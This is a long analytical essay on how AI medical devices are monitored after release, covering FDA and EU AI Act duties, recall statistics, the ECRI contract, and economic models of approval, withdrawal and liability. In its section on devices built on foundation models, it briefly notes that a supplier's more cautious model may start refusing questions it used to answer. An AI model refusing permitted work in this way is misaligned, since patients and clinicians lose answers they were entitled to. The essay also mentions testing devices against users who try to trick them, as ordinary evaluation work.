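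The FDA can also impose duties for particular devices. It can make approval of a PMA conditional on a further study, or set special controls when it creates a new device category through De Novo. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order surveillance of certain moderate- and high-risk devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health. For AI devices in general, *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) reports that draft guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift, but guidance is not binding. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must carry out the monitoring it commits to in the plan, but few AI devices have one.

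### What the EU requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Recital 155, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, cites systems that continue to learn as a particular reason for this monitoring. Under the recital, providers should also analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems. This partly addresses the danger in CERRE's hospital example, in which an improved risk score made another vendor's alarm less reliable. The second vendor might detect the problem through its own monitoring, but neither vendor would have to test the two systems together before the update.

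Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident once it has established a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or disrupted infrastructure. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already has a procedure for reporting harm to health.

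The fundamental-rights category matters most for systems such as the recruitment tool. If retraining makes the tool shortlist qualified women less often than qualified men, the provider may have to report unlawful discrimination even though nobody is injured. As with the collapsed lungs, someone first has to calculate the rates for each group.

Article 73 also forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. This is easy with a locked system, but a system that updates itself every night could overwrite the faulty version before anyone examines it. Its provider therefore needs to save each version or be able to stop the learning at once.

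The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed the Commission's duty under the original Article 72 to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a template. A document from the Council of the EU describes the removal of the prescribed plan as a way to offer more flexibility. Providers must still have a plan and include it in the technical documentation. But the added flexibility will make it harder for authorities to combine results from providers that each measure something different.

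The second change sends some incident reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities. This applies when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose AI model it is built on, with exceptions that include medical devices and other regulated products. It also applies to high-risk systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A single office that receives all the reports about one underlying model is more likely to notice that several products are failing for the same reason.

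The start date of these duties is less clear for regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital laws, dates the monitoring and reporting duties for these products from 2 August 2026, which would be two years before the requirements for the products themselves. A provider would then have to monitor whether its system met requirements that did not yet apply, for a year without the Commission's template. Hospitals would notice little difference until then, since EU device law already obliges manufacturers to monitor their devices.

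### Taking a bad version out of use

Once a problem is confirmed, someone must have the power to act on it. The table lists the main powers and duties, with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in the right-hand column.

| Who acts | United States | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other user | May stop using a device at any time | Must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk |
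| Manufacturer or provider | May correct or remove its devices, and must tell the FDA within ten working days if it does so to reduce a risk to health | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that does not meet the requirements |
| Regulator | May order a recall if the device would probably cause serious harm or death, and may withdraw a PMA | May order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and may ban or restrict the system if the provider does not act |

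In the United States, the word "recall" covers repairs as well as removals. If the manufacturer of the X-ray program sends every hospital a patch to fix a dangerous fault, the FDA can class that as a recall even though the hospitals keep the program. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves, and the FDA then grades each one by danger. In 2025 there were more than 1,100 recalls of medical devices of all kinds, including 145 in the most serious class, according to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*.

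The AI Act distinguishes a recall, in which the provider takes back or disables systems that customers already have, from a withdrawal, in which it stops further copies from reaching customers. The distinction matters little for software that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch off every copy in minutes.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is often the fastest correction, and going back to the last cleared version normally needs no new 510(k). It works well when an update caused the problem, but it would not have helped with the sepsis alert, because the patients had changed and the previous version would have been used on the same patients. In such a case the hospital has to switch the program off or wait for a retrained version, which may need a new approval.

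Rollback is also harder with automatic updates and local adaptation. If 200 hospitals have 200 versions, the manufacturer has to know which past version was sound at each hospital, and a hospital whose program has drifted slowly may have no obvious last good version. A manufacturer that keeps the test results for every version can at least use them to choose which one to restore.

The person nearest the patient can often act soonest. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, urged hospitals to settle who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. A hospital has to decide who may override the tool for one patient, who may suspend it for a whole unit and who may declare it safe to restart. Schabacker also doubted that a nominal human check offers much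 protection. Even if a radiologist must look at every X-ray, the hospital doesn't know how often a brief glance catches a serious error, so it needs to audit the check as well as the software.

### What the recall record reveals

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some many times, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. Of the 182 events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance (a figure Price also reports), about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

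In the first year, 3.4% of devices had their first recall. Another 3.1% followed in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that, so the yearly rate fell to about 1.6% and then to about 0.9%. This decline fits faults that were present at clearance and that users soon discovered. Drift should make the rate rise, because the world moves further from the training data each year. Either drift seldom becomes serious enough for a recall, or nobody notices it. The second explanation is at least as likely, given how long it takes to confirm a five-point fall.

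Among recalled devices, those without reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for devices validated on past data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. After adjusting for other factors, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made just over half of the devices but 98.7% of the recalled units.

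Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may push public companies to launch too early. A more innocent explanation is that widely sold products have more users who can discover a fault, and large companies have more staff to handle a recall. A recall happens only after somebody finds a problem, so a device with no recalls may be safe or may have few users. The count also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, although they came from the FDA's public databases.

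*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), an independent study of 903 devices, also found that those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. It estimated a recall rate 3.3 times as high for devices with use-related problems, but this estimate is much less certain because its range, 0.97 to 10.71, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Both studies rely on public summaries, so a manufacturer whose evidence appears to be missing may have done a good study without publishing it.

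*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence* finds that software changes, including design changes, contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices. Monitoring therefore has to cover updates that fix problems as well as the original product.

Repairs can also take a long time. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, and 20 had been open for more than three years. A recall can stay open after patients are no longer at risk, for example when a company has sent out the patch and is waiting for the last hospitals to confirm that they installed it.

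### Adverse event reports and required studies

The FDA's adverse event reports are even less useful for judging how well AI devices work. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) covers 429 reports about AI devices. The AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. In a 2025 study of the same database, Babic and colleagues found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports on AI devices. The scarcity of reports on the hundreds of other devices does not show that they had no problems.

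Hospital staff often don't know whether an AI system was wrong. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly responsible for quality, safety or compliance, whether they had encountered an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year. Of these, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey was small and may have attracted people already worried, but the large share of unsure answers is consistent with the gaps in the adverse event reports. ECRI has since opened its voluntary reporting network to AI errors and near misses. It investigates each report and tells the sender what it found, which gives busy staff more reason to report.

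Required studies could in principle supply what individual reports can't, but their record is mixed. In a 2015 report, the US Government Accountability Office examined 313 postmarket device studies that the FDA had ordered as a condition of approval since 2007. Manufacturers had completed 20% of them, and 72% were still under way. Of 392 surveillance studies under section 522, 88% were inactive, often because the manufacturer had stopped selling the device or had merged several studies into one. These figures are old and cover all kinds of devices. They are also less relevant to AI because few AI devices go through the PMA pathway, where the FDA usually attaches such studies.

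Few manufacturers voluntarily measure how their devices affect patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. He could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For most devices, hospitals therefore have no baseline figure for patient benefit that would let them measure a decline.

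### The argument over who should do the work

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It wanted ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time (Law, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, 2025). Its questions included which indicators to use and how to weight them, which data sources work best and how much of the monitoring people should do themselves (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA also wanted examples of methods that hospitals and companies already used at scale. The agency said the request set no new expectations (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

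Manufacturers replied that they already had the necessary procedures. The FDA's quality rules require them to collect feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes a comment that cites the relevant clauses. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, agreed that performance monitoring and data drift deserved attention but wanted companies to handle them through the same quality system. Separate rules for AI could make a company investigate one fault twice, under two procedures with different deadlines.

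Hospitals were more worried about staff and money. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) was written on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations. According to 24x7, a medical equipment magazine, the association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to consider rural and safety-net hospitals, which often treat poorer patients and lack the equipment and specialists for monitoring. If a radiologist takes two minutes to re-read a scan, checking one program once with the 2,050 scans in the X-ray example would take about 68 hours. A hospital with 20 such programs would need more than 1,300 hours.

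Manufacturers are right that an AI monitoring plan can fit within the existing quality system. But a company can follow the current clauses by waiting for complaints, and a collapsed lung that goes unnoticed won't lead to one. The FDA would still have to say how often a company should check confirmed outcomes and how large a drop in performance should trigger action. It could do that without creating a second procedure.

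Hospitals have the stronger case, and the best response is to share the work. AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025), the newsletter of a medical informatics association, supports continuous monitoring and wants institutions to share data for combined reports. A small hospital that can't confirm 250 cases in a year could contribute 20 to a common pool. The manufacturer could pay for the re-reading, since it earns money from every copy. If regulators concentrate on devices whose errors can kill, as the hospitals propose, most of the 20 programs will need only cheap checks on inputs and outputs. Coleman (2025), writing from a think tank's point of view in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, argues that some faults emerge slowly because the data change gradually or the failure is rare. Cheap checks would still miss many of the rare failures, so hospitals would have to accept some risk in return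 for the lower cost.

The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has started to build a registry where health systems will share results on an agreed set of measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Participation is voluntary, so the hospitals with the weakest monitoring are the least likely to appear in it.

### The ECRI contract

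ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. It will set up an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of their data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports (Yesil, 2026). It will also test selected devices in its own laboratory (康). Recruitment of hospitals will run until March 2027, so if the 12 months of data collection start after that, the first results are well over a year away.

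Laboratory tests should help ECRI work out why a program's performance has dropped. If the X-ray program misses more cases at one hospital but still does as well on a fixed set of images as it did at clearance, the hospital's patients, scanners or routines have probably changed. If it does worse on the fixed images too, an update is probably the cause.

Twelve months of data is also close to the minimum needed to detect a modest fall. A hospital with five confirmed cases a week would collect about 260 in that time, just enough to detect a drop from 90% to 85% in one program. ECRI can detect such a drop sooner by combining data from several hospitals, provided that they run the same version and record which one. It also needs some hospitals that are short of staff and equipment, because many of the volunteers will probably be large teaching hospitals, which resemble the places where manufacturers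 tested their products.

Nothing in the published descriptions of the contract indicates that ECRI can suspend or recall a device. If its dashboard shows that a program's performance has deteriorated, the manufacturer, the FDA and each hospital will still have to decide how to respond.

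## How much to prove before release and how much after

A regulator can err by letting a harmful new system onto the market or by keeping a good one off. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call these Type I and Type II errors. Longer testing before release makes Type I errors rarer, but patients go without a good system while the tests run.

Approving a harmful product is easier to recognize as a mistake than withholding a beneficial one. Some of the injuries from a harmful product come to light, while nobody can identify the patients a withheld product would have saved. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a critique of the FDA's drug reviews, therefore argues that wrongly withholding a drug is not a self-correcting error. The contrast is weaker for diagnostic software, because the harm to patients when it misses a collapsed lung often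 goes unnoticed too.

Some evidence can come only from use. Slate Star Codex, a blog, gives the example of nefazodone, an antidepressant that companies withdrew after it turned out to cause one extra case of liver failure per 300,000 patient-years. A typical drug study has perhaps 500 patients. If each took the drug for a year, 600 such studies would find one extra case on average. Regulators therefore have to decide how much they need to know before use begins.

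### An example over 24 months

Suppose a system will be useful for 24 months and has a 10% chance of being harmful. A good system provides one unit of benefit a month, and a harmful one does 12 units of harm a month.

A regulator could first require a perfect test that takes six months. There is a 90% chance that the system passes and is then useful for 18 months, so the expected value is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 units.

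The regulator could instead allow release at once and withdraw the system after T months if it proves harmful. The expected value is then 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 12 × T, or 21.6 − 1.2T.

| Months until a harmful system is off the market | Value of immediate release | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| 4.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 16.2 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
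| 24 (never withdrawn) | −7.2 | 16.2 |

Release with monitoring is the better choice only if the regulator detects the harm and withdraws the system within 4.5 months. One hospital would take too long to detect a modest fall in the X-ray program's accuracy, but 200 hospitals that pooled their results would easily detect it in time.

The 24 months do not affect the break-even point. Testing first gives up 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 units of expected benefit, while releasing first adds 1.2 units of expected harm for each month that harm continues. The two are equal at 5.4 ÷ 1.2 = 4.5 months. The initial estimate of risk greatly affects this point. If the chance of harm is 5%, the regulator has 9.5 months to find the harm, but if it is 20%, the regulator has only two.

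### Three thresholds

In practice, evidence arrives gradually, and a regulator has to decide when it has seen enough. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this decision in two phases. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare starts with a belief about how likely a product is to be good. Before release, tests cost money, and their noisy results raise or lower that belief. After release, use provides evidence at no direct cost, perhaps at a different speed, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

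The best policy has three thresholds for the belief that the product is good:

- At the rejection threshold, s*, the planner stops testing and abandons the product.
- At the adoption threshold, S*, the planner releases it.
- At the withdrawal threshold, z*, the planner takes a released product off the market.

The thresholds always come in the order s* ≤ z* ≤ S*, so a product may need stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay on it. A regulator may therefore be consistent in keeping a product it would not admit today. Before release, the regulator can still learn from tests that harm few people, but in the model it cannot return to testing after release, and withdrawal is final.

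In the 24-month example, a month of use breaks even when the system has a 12 in 13 chance of being good, or about 92.3%. At 90%, the system loses an average of 0.3 units a month. Releasing it can still make sense, because the planner can withdraw it if the results are bad and keep using it if they are good. For the same reason, the withdrawal threshold is below 92.3%. The threshold can be lower if use reveals more quickly whether the system is good. If monitoring revealed nothing, the planner should not release this system without a test.

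### Approval, withdrawal and liability

In practice a firm runs the tests and earns the profits. Henry and colleagues assume the firm earns the same each month whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. They compare three ways to change this behavior. The best one depends largely on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm.

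Under liability, the firm pays for each month that a harmful product is on the market. If the firm captures the whole benefit of a good product and must pay for the whole harm of a bad one, it has the same incentives as the planner, and no approval is necessary.

Now suppose the developer captures only half of the benefit, or 0.5 units a month. If it still bore all the harm, it would abandon too many products and withdraw others too early. Charging it 6.5 units a month for a harmful system would leave it with a loss of 6 from that system and a gain of 0.5 from a good one. Both are half of society's figures, so it would withdraw at the right time. But it would still pay the full cost of testing, so it would abandon some products too soon and release others too early.

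A regulator can also order a firm to withdraw a system when the evidence becomes bad enough, without making the firm pay for earlier harm. The firm then tests more before release than it would under a liability charge that led it to withdraw at the same point, because a successful launch is worth more to it.

Approval adds control over the release itself, but the regulator still can't make a firm continue with a product it wants to abandon. The best combination therefore varies:

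| Benefit of a good product to people other than the firm | Best combination in the model |
|---|---|
| None | Full liability is enough |
| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the planner's thresholds, with some liability |
| Large | Approval and withdrawal at more lenient thresholds, without liability |

Firms keep testing weak products in the hope of a lucky result when the products would bring little benefit to others, and liability discourages this. When the benefit to others is large, firms give up too soon, so the regulator should make it easier to succeed. Henry and colleagues note that unlimited subsidies for testing would also keep firms from giving up too soon. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) develops a more limited subsidy, in which the regulator pays part of the cost of a trial that proceeds in steps.

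Henry and colleagues see the same pattern in real industries. Drugs take an average of 12 years from preclinical testing to FDA approval, and their makers rarely face liability. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, in an industry where liability matters more. These examples fit the model, but they don't show that lenient regulation was wise. Two of the aircraft later crashed, and lenient regulation can also result from a shortage of experts or too much industry influence.

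The model also implies that approval should protect a manufacturer from lawsuits only when a good product greatly benefits people other than the firm. The US Supreme Court gave a device maker this protection in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) but refused it to a drug maker in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The device in *Riegel* had gone through the PMA pathway, which very few AI devices use.

### When safety rules work better than lawsuits

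In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the legal economist Steven Shavell identifies four factors that decide between safety rules and liability. Rules are more attractive when:

1. the authority knows more about the risk than the firms do;
2. a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for;
3. victims are unlikely to sue;
4. rules are relatively cheap to administer.

His model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), combines the second and third factors. A firm decides how much care to take based on what it expects to pay, which is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. If an accident would cause $1 million of harm, but the firm has only $400,000 and one victim in four sues, the firm acts as if the harm were only $100,000.

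Rules have a different weakness, because a regulator that can't tell firms apart sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell therefore usually prefers to combine the two, with a minimum standard somewhat lower than rules alone would require and liability to push the more dangerous firms above it. Liability adds nothing if lawsuits are too rare or firms are too poor to pay damages.

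The third factor matters a lot for the X-ray program, because a patient may never learn that it missed a collapsed lung. The first factor is less clear. The manufacturer knows its model best, but only someone with results from many hospitals knows how well it works in use. Lawsuits can also come very late. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) describes a 2019 California judgment against the paint maker Sherwin-Williams over lead paint, which had been banned in 1978.

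Liability also has a weakness when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that even a charge equal to the full harm then fails. Suppose the developer in the example believes its system has a 1% chance of being harmful, while society puts the chance at 10%. Even if the developer had to bear every loss, it would expect to gain 0.87 units a month and would release at once, while society would expect to lose 0.3. The developer may sincerely believe its estimate, which makes the problem harder to solve with penalties.

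Fines can also discourage firms from looking for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that needs proof of harm to impose a fine. A firm that investigates its own product may supply that proof, so if the regulator would otherwise leave the product on sale, the firm is better off not investigating. The model covers products that firms can't easily modify. A software company has more reason to investigate, because it may be able to fix any harm it finds.

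### Why regulators wait

Approval can overcome this reluctance. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) defines approval regulation by the regulator's power to compel firms to experiment before release and its power to veto or withdraw a product. In the paper's model, the experiments help users even if approval hardly improves the products, because users have more confidence in what they buy and switch more readily to something better. For an adaptive system, that benefit shrinks as updates make the product less like the version tested.

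Carpenter's earlier model, *Protection without Capture* (2004), explains why a regulator may demand more testing than the example would justify. An agency such as the FDA guards its reputation for protecting the public, so it treats approval as irreversible or hard to reverse. It waits to approve a product until the benefits exceed both the risks and the value of what it could learn from a longer review. Firms it knows well get faster decisions, even with a below-average safety record, because the agency has less left to learn about them.

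Congress, by contrast, has pushed for faster decisions. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees and the FDA has to decide within a set time, originally 12 months for standard applications and six for priority ones. Carpenter traces flaws in US drug review to laws like this, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

An agency that treats approval as irreversible when it could easily withdraw the product wastes the main advantage of software. In the example, requiring the six-month test would lose 4.2 units if the agency could remove a harmful system within a month.

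### Starting with a few users

When the risk is very uncertain, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator first limit release to a small group, then use the results to decide between general release and withdrawal. In their model this gives the best outcome, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer privately believes. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time.

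If only a tenth of users receive the system until the regulator knows whether it is harmful, its expected value in the example is 21.6 − 0.93T, where T is the number of months the regulator takes to find out. Limited release beats the six-month test if the regulator knows within 5.8 months, compared with 4.5 months for full release. This advantage over full release grows with the harm the system could do. If a harmful system did 120 units of harm a month instead of 12, the regulator would have to catch it within about two weeks for full release to beat the test, but within 2.7 months for limited release.

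However, a tenth of the users produce only a tenth of the cases. If full release revealed the harm in one month and limited release took ten, full release would be worth 20.4 units and limited release 12.3. Limited release therefore works best for severe faults that show up even among a few users. It would not have revealed the danger of nefazodone.

### Harm that withdrawal cannot undo

In the example so far, withdrawal stops all further harm and causes no loss. If a harmful system also does 54 units of permanent damage on its first day, the expected damage is 5.4 units, which cancels the whole advantage of early release even if the regulator detects the harm immediately. If the first-day damage is more than 54 units, testing first is always better.

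If nobody can reverse the release, monitoring has no value as a safeguard. Immediate release is then worth −7.2 units, compared with 16.2 for testing first. Guerreiro and colleagues allow irreversible release only for systems whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harms.

Many cases lie in between. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) covers activities that are costly to undo but whose effects become clear only after they begin. It also identifies when a regulator should promise not to re-examine its decision. A hospital faces a similar cost when it withdraws a tool it has organised its work around. If withdrawal costs 20 units, the time limit in the example falls from 4.5 to 2.8 months.

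### A test that makes mistakes

No real test is perfect. Suppose the six-month test catches 80% of harmful systems and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If the regulator also monitors the systems that pass, testing first is worth 14.58 − 0.24T. Immediate release is now better if the regulator can remove a harmful system within 7.3 months.

An imperfect test makes early release more attractive, but it also makes monitoring after a test more valuable, because each catches some of what the other misses. If removal takes ten months, immediate release is worth 9.6 units, the test without monitoring 10.3, and the test with monitoring 12.2.

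Mistakes in testing also make limits on liability more damaging. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) finds that a cap on what a developer can lose distorts its decisions only when the test lets some harmful products through. If the test stops all of them, the developer never causes the losses that the cap would limit.

### A regulator that is slow to withdraw

The time limit covers both detecting the harm and deciding to withdraw the system. Each month of delay in withdrawing a harmful system loses 12 units. If hospitals discover the problem after three months and the regulator takes another two to act, immediate release is worth 15.6 units, which is less than the test is worth.

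Henry and colleagues give reasons to expect delays in withdrawing products. The US Federal Aviation Administration rarely uses its power to ground aircraft, and weak monitoring of drugs after approval makes timely withdrawal difficult. This undermines their case for lenient approval, which assumes that a planner can withdraw a product when the evidence crosses the threshold. A regulator that can't act quickly should ask for more proof before release, or obtain the power to suspend a system while it investigates.

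### A system that changes faster than monitoring can judge it

Henry and colleagues assume that a product is either good or bad and stays that way, so each month of evidence adds to the last. This assumption fails for an adaptive system. Suppose a manufacturer releases a new version every month, each with its own 10% chance of being harmful, and monitoring takes three months to show whether a version is harmful. The manufacturer would not learn whether January's version was harmful until April, when hospitals would already be using a later one.

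Withdrawal then always comes too late, so the system loses an average of 0.3 units a month, or 7.2 over 24 months, the same as with no monitoring. A six-month test before the first release would help for only one month, because its result applies only to the first version.

Testing every update would help much more. If the test let all good versions through and stopped 90% of harmful ones, about 1.1% of the versions in use would be harmful, and the system would gain an average of 0.86 units a month.

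A fresh 10% risk each month is pessimistic, since most updates resemble the version before them. With a 2% risk, the system would gain 0.74 units a month even without testing or monitoring. But a good version that the manufacturer never updated would gain a full unit a month. Unless drift was making the old version worse, updates would have to raise the monthly benefit of a good version by more than a quarter to justify their risk.

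Other assumptions in Henry and colleagues' model also fit adaptive systems poorly. Henry and colleagues assume one product, whereas local adaptation divides the evidence among many versions and slows learning after release. They also assume that everyone sees the test results, but under a predetermined change control plan most results stay with the manufacturer, so a regulator can't use them to decide whether to withdraw the product.

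Withdrawal is also final in the model. Early release is safer than in the model if a software company can roll back a faulty update and release a repaired one.

A regulator can leave much of the proof until after release if a system changes slowly, any harm it does is reversible, and monitoring is fast. Faster updates require more proof before each release. A regulator could let manufacturers either wait for monitoring results on one version before releasing the next, or pass a stricter test for every update.

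## Medical devices built on general-purpose models

The maker of the imaginary X-ray program trained its own model and decides when to replace it. Other manufacturers build devices on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company trains, runs and updates. The FDA calls such models foundation models. A device that depends on one is harder to test, and its manufacturer may not control when the model changes.

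A chat program might advise patients recovering from surgery at home whether they need emergency care. Patients can type anything and the program can answer in countless ways, so no single figure like "finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs" can describe how good it is. If it sent 1,000 patients to hospital when only 50 needed emergency care, it would miss nobody but cause 950 needless trips. Its advice could also depend on how a patient words the question or how long the conversation has lasted. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two patients who type the same question may get different answers. This means the program is not, strictly speaking, a locked system, even if nobody updates it.

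If the supplier makes its model more cautious about medical topics, the chat program may start refusing questions that it used to answer, even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. Other parts of the device can change too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also lists prompts (standing instructions to the model), retrieval strategies (how the device looks up documents) and guardrails (limits on what it may answer).

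### How the FDA might grade the risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions and no rules. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

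The FDA suggests grading each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives several of the agency's examples:

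| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

A manufacturer could not lower its software's risk grade by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. The FDA would assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. It might also grade software for patients as riskier than the same software for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake.

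Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) compares the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in the standard method of risk analysis for devices. But independence is only a rough stand-in for probability, because a program that gives advice may be wrong far more often than one that acts alone. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

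### An exam for software

The FDA is considering a pre-release evaluation modelled on the way doctors qualify. A manufacturer can't test a chat program on every possible conversation, just as doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet, so it would test a sample of skills. It would test the finished device, with its own prompts and guardrails, rather than the foundation model alone.

The first stage, benchmarking, has ten elements, from which the manufacturer would choose according to the device's use and risk. Three cover safety behaviours, such as recognising an emergency, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to trick it, and indicating uncertainty. Four cover clinical skills, including dose calculations and follow-up questions. Two test whether performance holds up when a question is reworded or the patient speaks a different dialect. The last applies to software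 that plans and carries out several steps. Such software should, for example, stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The second stage is clinical confirmation. According to Innolitics, the FDA lists five methods in order of increasing rigour:

1. running the device on real patients' past data;
2. running it silently during live care;
3. having trained actors play patients;
4. asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases;
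5. carrying out a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the agency might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a clinician of median ability.

An exam of this kind is a sensible way to test open-ended software, but it needs to be large. A chat program that recognises all 300 emergencies in a test could still miss about 1% of emergencies in general. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data. The comparison with doctors is also imperfect because a supplier can replace a model overnight, so the model in use may not be the one that took the exam.

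Grading thousands of free-text answers is expensive, and the FDA is considering letting a language model do it. The grader would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer, so a manufacturer could not use one of its supplier's models to grade another. Lenz regards the two stages as familiar device testing under new names. Her more basic criticism is that the paper does not discuss how a manufacturer should write the design requirements that would determine the pass marks.

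### Less proof before release, more afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring. It mentions periodically repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

Innolitics is strongly in favour, but it sells the engineering work that such monitoring needs. Lenz recalls that the FDA has offered a similar trade in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

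Reviewing conversations is too slow to replace proof before release for a chat program that tells patients whether to seek emergency care, because a single wrong answer can be fatal. Suppose one in 200 of the program's answers is dangerous, and an update doubles that to one in 100. By the same formula as for the X-ray program, clinicians would have to review about 1,600 conversations to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase. At five minutes each, that would take more than 130 hours.

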